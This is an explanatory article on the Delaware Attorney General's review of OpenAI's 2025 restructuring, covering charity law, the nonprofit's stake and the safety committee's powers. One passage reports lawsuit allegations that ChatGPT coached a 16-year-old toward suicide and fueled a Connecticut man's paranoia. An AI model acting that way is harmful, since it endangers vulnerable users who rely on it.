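# The Delaware Attorney General's review of OpenAI's restructuring

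## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the Attorney General's power over it

A charity controls OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. From October 2024 to October 2025, the Attorney General of Delaware, Kathy Jennings, reviewed a plan to restructure the company so that it could raise money on more ordinary terms. She could have challenged the plan in court. On October 28, 2025, she announced in a Statement of No Objection that she would not, in return for commitments from OpenAI on safety and on the charity's continuing control. OpenAI completed the restructuring the same day. Rob Bonta, the Attorney General of California, reached a parallel agreement with OpenAI, dated October 27.

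Mat Marshall, a spokesman for Jennings, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* that state intervention at this level "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals.

### The charity and its capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation called OpenAI, Inc., which became the OpenAI Foundation in 2025. Its legal purpose, which OpenAI calls its mission, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit has no shareholders. It raised $130.5 million from donors, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter that legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI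 employees sent to the two attorneys general in April.

That was not nearly enough to pay for the computing power OpenAI needed, so in 2019 the board created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and placed restrictions on it. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers told Bonta that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years before.

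The nonprofit controlled the for-profit through OpenAI GP LLC, a manager company it wholly owned. The for-profit's operating agreement, which applied to every investor and employee, placed the duty to the mission above any obligation to make a profit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

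The profit caps limited how much each investor could ever earn, with any returns above the cap going to the nonprofit. Suppose an investor put in $10 million under a cap of twenty times the stake (an invented figure, since OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its current caps). The investor would keep returns up to $200 million, and the nonprofit would own the rest. Such a cap reduces investors' returns only if the company becomes enormously valuable. OpenAI had that outcome in mind in 2019, when it expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff.

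By 2024, the nonprofit's board had authority over the whole enterprise. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board, only a nonvoting observer for less than a year. Microsoft's contract also excluded AGI, which OpenAI had reserved for the nonprofit to govern. In practice, the board's authority had limits. In November 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, but he returned after nearly all of OpenAI's employees took his side.

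### Why investors wanted a change

Start-up investors normally get shares, but OpenAI offered capped interests in a company that told them it might never make a profit and had no duty to. Its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined for this reason, and that those who did invest had required near-term changes to the structure. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* reported that OpenAI had promised investors they could have their money back if it did not convert within two years. On the day the restructuring closed, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

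In December 2024 OpenAI gave a further reason for restructuring: the old structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. *Not for Private Gain* disputed this, arguing that directors could already consider investors' interests when doing so served the mission, but could not favor investors at the mission's expense. It also pointed out that the complaints about an unfamiliar capital structure were really about the profit caps, and that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying that structure required giving up nonprofit control. The plan that went ahead bore this out by dropping the caps and keeping a form of nonprofit control.

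### The two plans

OpenAI published its first plan in December 2024. Under it, the for-profit would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. The PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it and spend the proceeds on health care, education and science.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, though the for-profit would still become a public benefit corporation. In a statement that Lawfare quoted, OpenAI credited civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the offices of the two attorneys general.

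| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Plan of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's role | Manages the business through its own subsidiary | Shareholder without control; runs charitable programs | Appoints and removes the PBC's directors; can veto some major decisions |
| Duty of those running the business | Mission ahead of profit | Balance mission, shareholders and others affected | The same balance, unless the charter alters it |
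| Investors' returns | Capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | No promise to keep the caps | Uncapped |
| Attorney General's reach into the business | Broad, through the nonprofit | Almost none | As far as the nonprofit's own powers go |

OpenAI said it was ending the profit caps because they had made sense when one dominant AGI effort seemed likely, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. The attorneys general did not restore them. In *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that regulators had agreed to let the company "kill its profit caps".

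The dispute over the May plan was mainly about fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of directors to act for someone else's benefit. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the corporation and its shareholders. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose in its charter. OpenAI's lawyers said this arrangement would make directors accountable to investors and keep them faithful to the mission, since only the nonprofit could appoint directors and it could remove them at any time.

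A second letter from Not for Private Gain (2025), in May, explained why the nonprofit's power to appoint the PBC's directors might not be enough. A PBC director owes the same balancing duty whoever appointed him. The nonprofit can dismiss a director who concludes that the balance favors profit, but his replacement faces the same facts under the same duty and may have to decide the same way. The public cannot enforce the PBC's purpose either, because only substantial shareholders can sue over it, and Not for Private Gain knew of no reported case in which any had. This is a good argument, and the group proposed writing the mission's priority into the PBC's charter. The October 2025 terms did so for safety and security issues and left the ordinary balance in place for everything else.

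### How an official comes to represent all of humanity

Shareholders can sue directors they believe are harming a company. A charity has beneficiaries instead of shareholders, and in Delaware the Attorney General represents them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

This power comes mainly from judges' decisions. It descends from the English idea of *parens patriae*, which treats the sovereign as father of the country. According to Brody in the *Indiana Law Journal*, essentially every state attorney general has some version of it. The Delaware Court of Chancery again described it as a long-standing common law responsibility in a ruling published in April 2026 (Delaware Courts, 2026).

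The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears corporate and trust disputes, explained why ordinarily only the Attorney General may exercise this power in *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979). The businessman Howard Hughes had founded a medical research charity and made himself its sole trustee. He died in 1976 without naming a successor, and two years later the charity's executive committee rewrote its charter to put itself in charge. The Attorney General and William Lummis, an administrator of Hughes's estate, took the matter to court. The court dismissed Lummis from the case. It reasoned that a charity's beneficiaries are a large and shifting class, and that often none of them can prove they will certainly gain anything. If each could sue, the people running the charity would face constant and vexatious litigation. The same concern applies to OpenAI, whose beneficiaries are probably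 as large and shifting a class as any charity's.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) is the leading authority on what the Attorney General can do. A family foundation had swapped its shares in Alleghany, a company the family ran, for shares in American Express. All four of the foundation's directors owned Alleghany stock, so they had an interest on both sides of the deal. The Attorney General wanted the court to apply trust law, which almost entirely forbids self-dealing. The court instead applied the looser rules of corporate law, which let a charity's directors approve a deal in which they have an interest if independent directors endorse it or a court finds it entirely fair. If no independent committee has approved the deal and the Attorney General thinks it harms the charity, he has the power and the duty to bring it before a court. By not challenging it, he "would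 effectively ratify it on behalf of the beneficiaries".

He objected that this left the beneficiaries dependent on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that Delaware law still puts the burden on him. He also lost the case because the foundation had received a better price than it could have found elsewhere.

In a passage that matters more for OpenAI, the court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose, and that any action posing a "palpable and identifiable threat" to it is *ultra vires*, beyond the corporation's legal powers. In a footnote it added that approval by disinterested directors does not make such a transaction binding. Most of OpenAI's directors counted as independent, so a self-dealing complaint might well have failed, and a challenge from Jennings would probably have rested on the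 threat to the mission.

Jennings had a serious case against the first plan but no assurance of winning it. The April letter argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of a leading AI developer. It cited a Pennsylvania case from 2002, in which the attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey, and the court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. But the Delaware Supreme Court had also written in *Oberly* that judges cannot second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions by a charity's directors, and OpenAI's board could argue that without new capital there would soon be no mission to protect. Jennings's case against the May plan, under which the nonprofit kept control, was weaker.

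She could seek several remedies. The Court of Chancery can block a transaction in advance by injunction or undo it afterwards by rescission. It can also declare changes to a charity's charter invalid, as the Attorney General sought in *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1984), a later stage of the Hughes dispute. The consumer group Public Citizen reminded her of a more drastic option in section 284 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets the Attorney General seek to revoke the charter of a corporation that has abused or misused its powers. But much of her leverage probably came from the delay a lawsuit would cause. Investors could reclaim their money if the conversion took too long, so even a lawsuit that OpenAI expected to win could have been expensive.

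Musk, by then the owner of a rival AI company, was already suing OpenAI in federal court, partly over his own donations. He also asked California for relator status, which is permission for a private party to sue in the state's name. Bonta's office refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's court filing *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The office wrote that Musk had not shown that his action would benefit the public and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). Musk had led a $97 billion bid for control of OpenAI two months before the refusal.

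### What a Statement of No Objection is

In the Statement, Jennings, the official who can sue for the beneficiaries, says that she will not sue to stop the recapitalization, given certain commitments. Bonta described his own position the same way when he told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. Jennings did not license OpenAI to build AI systems or certify that its systems were safe. The Statement is also not a court ruling, since no judge examined the recapitalization or found it fair to the nonprofit.

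Such a declaration still has legal weight. Under *Oberly*, an attorney general who lets a conflicted transaction proceed has in effect accepted it on the beneficiaries' behalf, so Jennings or a successor would find it awkward to challenge the same deal later. *Oberly* concerned self-dealing, and it is an open question how far its reasoning extends beyond that.

People with their own claims could still pursue them. The day after the announcement, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize" OpenAI's conduct with a hasty deal and promised to keep fighting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

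Jennings also kept her authority over the nonprofit and can still enforce its directors' duties. She has no equivalent authority over a PBC's directors, who answer to shareholders. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explained that she can influence the business only through the nonprofit's powers over it, for instance by suing if the nonprofit's directors fail to remove PBC directors who undermine the mission. So when she pressed for nonprofit control, she was also protecting her own office's jurisdiction, nearly all of which she would have lost under the first plan.

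### Why California had a say

OpenAI is chartered in Delaware but based almost entirely in California. The memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the company cites the state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which gives him primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. The act covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California, and the parties agreed in the memorandum that OpenAI's nonprofit does both.

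The extent of this authority had been in dispute. A coalition of California groups argued, in a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation, that Bonta had full jurisdiction because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in the state and had little to do with Delaware. OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point while talks with both offices were going well, but they mentioned the internal affairs doctrine, the rule that the law of a corporation's home state governs how its directors must behave. The California memorandum avoids a clash between the two states' laws by committing OpenAI to California's oversight and sending disputes under the agreement to a San Francisco court, while Delaware law still governs the directors' fiduciary duties.

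## How Delaware reviewed the plan, alone and with California

### The first questions

Public Citizen first asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI in January 2024, nine months before Delaware opened its own investigation. OpenAI's board had recently dismissed Altman and then taken him back. Public Citizen sent Bonta three more letters by the end of September. In an early letter, it urged his office to find out whether the for-profit had in effect taken control of the nonprofit.

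Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to convert. In a letter to OpenAI's lawyers, quoted by Axios, she asked for more information and wrote that her office needed to see the terms of any deal "prior to its consummation". She did not want charitable assets to pass to private interests "without due consideration". Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, answered that the nonprofit would continue to exist and would receive "full value" for its stake in the business. He did not say whether it would still control the business, which became the main issue of the next seven months.

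California put similar questions to OpenAI. On December 6, Deputy Attorney General Christopher Lamerdin asked the company how it planned to restructure, how it would move assets out of the nonprofit and what those assets were worth, according to CalMatters. He wanted answers by January 8. Bonta's investigation may well have started before Delaware's. In October 2025, he said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it had lasted a year and a half, so it would have started in the spring of 2024.

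At the end of December 2024, Jennings confirmed her own investigation of the conversion in a friend-of-the-court brief to a federal court in California, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). Musk had asked the court for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have stopped the conversion during his lawsuit. He and his fellow plaintiffs welcomed the investigation but complained that Delaware had come too late and could not protect their interests anyway, according to *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (Mealey's, 2025). They were right that Delaware could not protect their interests, since Jennings represents the charity's beneficiaries and not its donors or competitors.

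### The campaigns of April 2025

On April 9, 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders asked Bonta to sue OpenAI. Their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argued that OpenAI had been allowed to move its staff, research and computing resources into a for-profit in 2019 only because the nonprofit's board kept control of them. They said the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023 showed that this control did not work. They wanted Bonta to stop the restructuring, establish the full value of the charity's assets and transfer those assets to nonprofits with no ties to OpenAI.

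Their model was the conversion of nonprofit health insurers in the 1990s. Blue Cross of California, which had moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary, eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Public Citizen wanted much the same for OpenAI. In December 2024, it had told both attorneys general that any payment should go to new charities, arguing that the existing nonprofit no longer served its purpose.

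The former employees, law professors and Nobel laureates behind the *Not for Private Gain* letter asked the attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in charge, and also delivered the letter to OpenAI's board. They were more concerned with safety than with money. Nisan Stiennon, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, told NBC DFW that the company might one day build technology "that could get us all killed".

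OpenAI's critics disagreed about what to do with the nonprofit. Public Citizen and the petitioners thought its board could not be fixed, while Not for Private Gain called for giving that board firmer powers. The attorneys general's final position was much closer to that of Not for Private Gain.

### Who caused the May reversal

On May 5, less than four weeks after the petition, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice later wrote that this had followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. In its May 15 letter to Bonta, OpenAI said its own board had made the decision after "serious deliberation", and again mentioned its talks with civic leaders and the two offices.

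These accounts are compatible and differ mostly in who gets the credit. The attorneys general probably mattered most, because they could sue and OpenAI's investors were waiting for a conversion. But the talks were private, and Musk's lawsuit and the April campaigns were adding pressure for the same result at the time, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

How much OpenAI gave up is also disputed. Lovely argued in his newsletter, Obsolete, that the press and public treated the announcement as a great victory even though the new plan gave OpenAI most of what it had wanted from the old one. He seems right about the profit caps, but he understates the nonprofit's continuing power over the PBC's directors.

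The May 15 letter was OpenAI's formal answer to the petition. The petitioners' main complaint was that the nonprofit would lose all control, and after the reversal OpenAI could reply that it would not. Its lawyers added that the charity's assets were mainly its financial interests in the for-profit, which it still held. They said the nonprofit had received a stake in return for the 2019 transfer, at a fair value set by an independent appraisal. They rejected the comparison with health insurers because those cases had relied on statutes written for health facilities. They said a better comparison was Mozilla, a nonprofit foundation that controls the company behind the Firefox browser.

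The letter was weaker on the caps. The lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would exchange its existing interests for "a substantial equity stake", but they did not give a figure or explain how it would be set.

### Moelis and the search for a price

By late May, Jennings planned to hire an investment bank to help value OpenAI's assets independently, according to Bloomberg's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Benzinga, citing a Wall Street Journal report, described the job more narrowly as valuing the shares the nonprofit would hold in the new company. Jennings chose Moelis & Company and also retained outside lawyers, whom she did not name in her announcement.

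The Attorney General's office mostly deals with much smaller charities, so it had good reason to buy this help. OpenAI was then valued at $300 billion, based on its latest funding round, so each percentage point of the company that went to the nonprofit was worth $3 billion. Microsoft, which could block the deal, was bargaining over its own share and had hired a bank too.

### The letter of September 2025

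In the first week of September, OpenAI's lawyers met Jennings and Bonta in Wilmington, Delaware. By then the talks extended beyond corporate structure. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached him. The Wall Street Journal had also reported that ChatGPT fueled the paranoia of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself.

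On September 5, the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board that "whatever safeguards were in place did not work," according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this. They also reminded the board that its recapitalization plan "is subject to review," according to Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?* WJBC quoted them as wanting to make safety "a governing force" as discussions of the plan continued.

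An attorney general who objects to a chatbot's behavior would ordinarily need a consumer protection or product liability claim. Jennings and Bonta made clever use of charity law because they could instead treat harm to users as a failure of the charity's purpose while the charity was seeking their approval. Bonta made this argument in a statement quoted in Townhall's *AGs Push OpenAI for Transparency, Child Safety After Tragic Death*: "Humanity includes children." Delaware has remained interested in safety since the approval, and it served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in 2026, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

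The letter's effect on ChatGPT is harder to determine. Taylor replied that OpenAI was "fully committed" to addressing the concerns, and pointed to parental controls and alerts for parents of teenagers in acute distress. But OpenAI had announced those on September 2, three days before the letter. The lawsuit and the press coverage may have been enough to prompt them, perhaps with some help from the meeting in Wilmington. On October 27, the day before the decision, OpenAI announced further changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in a mental health crisis. In Lovely's view, these measures, along with the private negotiations, had persuaded the attorneys general not to sue.

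Bonta was also talking to Altman directly. On September 23 he said he was "encouraged" by a recent conversation with Altman and by OpenAI's actions since the Raine lawsuit, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). They spoke again in mid-October, and Altman wrote afterwards that he had told Bonta OpenAI would not "threaten to leave if sued". The Wall Street Journal had reported, however, that OpenAI executives were discussing a move out of California if the restructuring failed. The concessions Bonta announced included a promise to stay in the state.

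### The decision

When Jennings announced her decision on October 28, 2025, she said that in her review she had sought to put the safety mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and secure fair treatment for it, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology.

Senator Chris Coons of Delaware said he was "thrilled" in his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025). EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, was dissatisfied. One of its members, Orson Aguilar, complained in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* that OpenAI's nonprofit was still under the influence of the company it was meant to oversee.

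### What the nonprofit received

The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the PBC, worth about $130 billion. Those figures imply a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft held 27 percent, worth $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, worth $235 billion.

The nonprofit will also get more shares if the company's value grows more than tenfold within 15 years, from $500 billion to over $5 trillion. OpenAI did not announce how many shares, but a person involved in the discussions told The Information that they could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reaches $5 trillion. The nonprofit also has a right to use the PBC's research, models and staff, which is valuable but hard to price.

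In return, the nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the profit caps. Whether that was a good exchange depends almost entirely on how valuable OpenAI becomes. According to the petitioners, the old structure would have given the nonprofit no profits for years, then at most 2 percent for the foreseeable future.

An example makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose that the caps let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total. (This is an invented figure, and the table leaves out the extra shares and treats the company's value as money to be divided.)

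| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | At most $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30.9 trillion | $29.9 trillion | $8 trillion |

The nonprofit's shares and the profit caps are worth the same to it when the company's value is about 1.35 times the total of the caps, whatever that total is. Below that point the shares are worth more, and far above it the caps would have been worth several times as much. The last row uses a figure Lovely derived from the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth.

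The exchange looks bad even if the outcome in that last row is unlikely. If $500 billion and $30.9 trillion were the only possible outcomes, the nonprofit would gain about $120 billion from the exchange in the first case and lose about $22 trillion in the second. On average it would lose if the larger outcome had a chance of more than about 1 in 180. OpenAI wrote the caps for exactly that outcome, even if the figures sound implausible.

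### Was the price fair?

The best argument for the price is that the nonprofit's old claim, a right to profits above a cap, might never have paid out. OpenAI said the old structure was driving investors away, and the claim was worth little if the company could not raise the money to reach the cap. The nonprofit now holds ordinary shares it can sell, which Taylor said gave it "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

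The critics doubt that the caps hindered fundraising. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that a cap of 100 times the original investment hardly limits a company's ability to raise funds. Lovely said that investors would have had little reason to fight the caps unless they thought OpenAI might reach them. This is a strong argument, though some investors may simply have wanted shares they understood.

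On September 11, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would get a stake of $100 billion. The next day, Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, wrote in the group's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that the sum might be too small. He suggested estimating what OpenAI would be worth with the caps still in place and subtracting that from its current value of about $500 billion. Under his proposal, the nonprofit should receive at least the difference for giving up the caps.

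OpenAI's own complaint about reluctant investors supports Weissman's premise that the caps held down its value. But nobody can observe the value with the caps in place, because recent investors had already paid prices that assumed a change of structure. If that value was $350 billion, his minimum would be $150 billion. If it was $400 billion, the final stake would pass his test.

Buyers usually pay extra for control of a company, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that control alone should entitle the nonprofit to 20 to 40 percent of the PBC, or $100 billion to $200 billion. Weissman had valued control at $30 billion or more in the autumn of 2024, when OpenAI was worth far less. Musk's group offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February 2025, in a letter of intent that Fortune (2025) published. That was about 62 percent of the $157 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI the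 previous October, and 62 percent of $500 billion would be $310 billion.

OpenAI called the bid a sham and said it was irrelevant anyway, since the nonprofit was not selling control. The bid is poor evidence of a price because it came from a rival who was suing to stop the restructuring. OpenAI's point about control is also formally correct. The power to appoint the PBC's directors comes from special Class N shares, so the nonprofit could sell its whole 26 percent stake and keep that power, according to Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

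If the nonprofit still has real control, it needed no payment for control, and the whole 26 percent was compensation for its financial rights. If the restructuring weakened that control, the 26 percent had to compensate the nonprofit for both. By Mowshowitz's range, control alone would account for at least three-quarters of it.

Moelis may have worked through all of this, but Jennings's announcement gave none of the firm's figures, and her office does not appear to have published the firm's analysis. The public therefore cannot check whether Moelis put any value on the small chance of an enormous payout, the source of most of the disagreement. None of the eight commitments Jennings listed sets the size of the nonprofit's stake.

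## What OpenAI agreed to in October 2025 and how strong the terms are

OpenAI made eight commitments to Jennings, covering control of the PBC, safety decisions, and the help the nonprofit can demand from the company. The Delaware Department of Justice listed them in its announcement, which summarizes the longer Statement of No Objection. Much of the detail comes from the California memorandum and from the PBC's charter, which Lovely obtained and published.

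The announcement left out a lot. Not for Private Gain (2026) compared the two states' terms paragraph by paragraph and showed that Jennings had obtained nearly everything Bonta had.

| Term in the California memorandum | In Delaware's announcement | In Delaware's full Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Contract giving the Safety and Security Committee an effective approval right | No | Yes |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | "Advance notice", with no number of days | Yes |
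| Regular meetings with the Attorney General | No | Yes |
| Yearly public report on progress toward the mission | No | Yes |
| Majority of independent directors on the PBC's board | No | Yes |
| Headquarters in California | No | No |

### Control of the PBC

The nonprofit's Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and the power to remove them and veto certain decisions. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, to sell itself or its material assets, or to issue more Class N shares. In most cases it also needs approval to create other shares that carry a vote on directors. Without that requirement, the PBC could issue enough of those shares to outvote the nonprofit.

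Not for Private Gain found that the PBC's charter also lets other shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds shareholder vote, though they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The group worried that investors would use this against directors who cared too much about the mission. That would be hard for now. If votes follow ownership, the other shareholders have 74 percent, so about nine-tenths of their shares would have to vote together, and Microsoft alone could prevent that. The nonprofit would also choose the replacement. The risk will grow if OpenAI issues new shares and the nonprofit's stake shrinks.

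A more serious weakness is that the nonprofit can choose to give up control. Under the California memorandum, its control lasts "so long as" it holds the Class N shares, and its board decides whether to keep them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, asked what would happen if Altman wanted the board to give them up. The best answer is that the nonprofit's directors owe their duty to the mission, so Jennings or Bonta could sue. Surrendering control of a leading AI developer would probably be the "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's purpose that *Oberly v. Kirby* forbids.

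The nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares. Surrendering the shares would presumably count as a change of control, though the terms don't name it. In California, the notice must include all material facts, and an incomplete notice doesn't count. The attorneys general can hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense.

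But the notice requirement doesn't give Jennings a veto, and the change can go ahead if nobody has gone to court by the end of the 21 days. Three weeks is far shorter than the year she spent on the recapitalization, though it is probably long enough to ask a judge for a temporary order.

The PBC must also have the same mission as the nonprofit. This commitment does little by itself, because outside safety and security the PBC's directors can still weigh the mission against shareholders' interests. Jennings added that the PBC would follow the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that is separate from the PBC's legal charter. The OpenAI Charter includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that this document was "one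 of the key concessions that we got". Not for Private Gain also described the OpenAI Charter as important, but pointed out that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if OpenAI wrote it into the PBC's legal charter, which OpenAI has not done.

OpenAI's promise to Bonta to keep both headquarters in California also has an exception. The promise is subject to the directors' fiduciary duties and the nonprofit's ability to advance the mission, so a board that thought the mission required a move could give notice and leave the state.

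### Who decides on safety

The PBC's directors usually balance competing interests, but on safety and security issues, the safety and security clause requires them to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The clause is in the charter article that states the PBC's public benefit, and the PBC can't amend that article without the nonprofit's approval. Not for Private Gain regretted that the clause did not explicitly cover other subjects on which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

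It is hard to decide what counts as a safety issue. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Mowshowitz quoted, warned that OpenAI might treat pricing, partnerships, release dates and the allocation of computing power as ordinary business. The best reply is that the clause covers "all actions and decisions" that members of the Safety and Security Committee take in that role. In 80,000 Hours' November 2025 podcast episode *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote Not for Private Gain's statement, said there was at least an argument that the committee decides for itself what falls within its remit. If so, a release date becomes a safety issue once the committee takes it up. This reading is persuasive, but it doesn't help with decisions that the committee never hears about.

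The committee had four members at the time. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The others were Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general who specializes in cybersecurity; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Altman had been a member but had stepped down.

Under the commitments, the committee stays within the nonprofit. It can require the PBC to reduce a model's risks, and can halt a release even if the model's risks fall within OpenAI's own thresholds. Because the committee belongs to the nonprofit and the models belong to the PBC, the two must also sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee's powers also depend on a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on September 15,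 2024. According to Not for Private Gain, OpenAI had published neither the contract nor the resolution by September 2026.

Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the approval right goes. For example, it's unclear whether the committee can stop a model's training. The committee oversees the development and deployment of models, but the most severe measure in the published terms is halting a release. Rob Wiblin, who hosted the 80,000 Hours episode, guessed that the committee could probably stop training too. OpenAI could argue otherwise, which would matter if a model became dangerous while still inside the company.

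Kolter can't sit on the PBC's board while he chairs the committee. He can attend all meetings of that board and its committees as an observer, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive and anything else they are given on safety. This arrangement is sensible because it keeps him informed without giving him a duty to shareholders.

Everyone on the nonprofit's nine-member board except Kolter was also on the PBC's board, including the other three members of the committee. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize Not for Private Gain, said in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* that this overlap significantly undermined the nonprofit's power to hire and fire PBC directors. The nonprofit's directors would mostly be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the problem was somewhat smaller, because the directors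 owe a duty to the mission when they act for the nonprofit, and the attorneys general can enforce that duty.

The overlap probably does the least harm on safety, where directors who sit on both boards must put the mission first in both roles. On other matters, they must be loyal to the mission when acting for the nonprofit and balance different interests when acting for the PBC. OpenAI agreed to train them every year in keeping these duties separate. Outside lawyers and the PBC's chief compliance officer will run the training, but the officer is an odd choice because the training is meant to teach directors independence from the company the officer works for.

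OpenAI also agreed that, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, would serve on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. California's version requires one "current" director besides him, so read literally, it requires an existing director to leave the PBC's board. Under Delaware's version, OpenAI could recruit someone new instead. Both versions would still let most of the nonprofit's directors serve on both boards.

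A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board judges who qualifies. The board had eight members in October 2025. Altman was an employee, and Lovely noted that three others, Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or stood to gain from its success. If those four did not count as independent, the board would have only four independent directors, one short of a majority.

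### What the nonprofit can ask for

The nonprofit has a right to use the PBC's models, research, intellectual property and staff. California's terms make this right fairly strong. The PBC must provide, free of charge, whatever the nonprofit reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The PBC can't end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent. The PBC's one protection is that any access to research and intellectual property must preserve their value.

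This may matter more for safety than for charity. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Wiblin thought dozens of technical advisers and staff would not be excessive. Whitmer said the committee should be able to use the PBC's employees, models and computing power to oversee it. That would be much better than nothing, but those employees would still depend on the PBC for their careers, so the committee would do well to hire some people of its own if it wanted frank advice.

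### An example: a disputed release

Suppose OpenAI's staff test a new model and find that it falls below every risk threshold, so the company's rules permit its release. Kolter reads the results and still concludes that the model is unsafe.

Kolter can't stop the release alone, because the power belongs to the committee. If the committee decides by majority, he needs the votes of two of the other three members. They might hesitate because they also sit on the PBC's board, and a delay might cost the company billions of dollars. Not for Private Gain added that the nonprofit's right to extra shares if the company grows tenfold within 15 years might bias the committee toward speed. If the others outvote Kolter, the company can release the model. He could still complain to the full nonprofit board or to the attorneys general, but the published terms give him no formal appeal.

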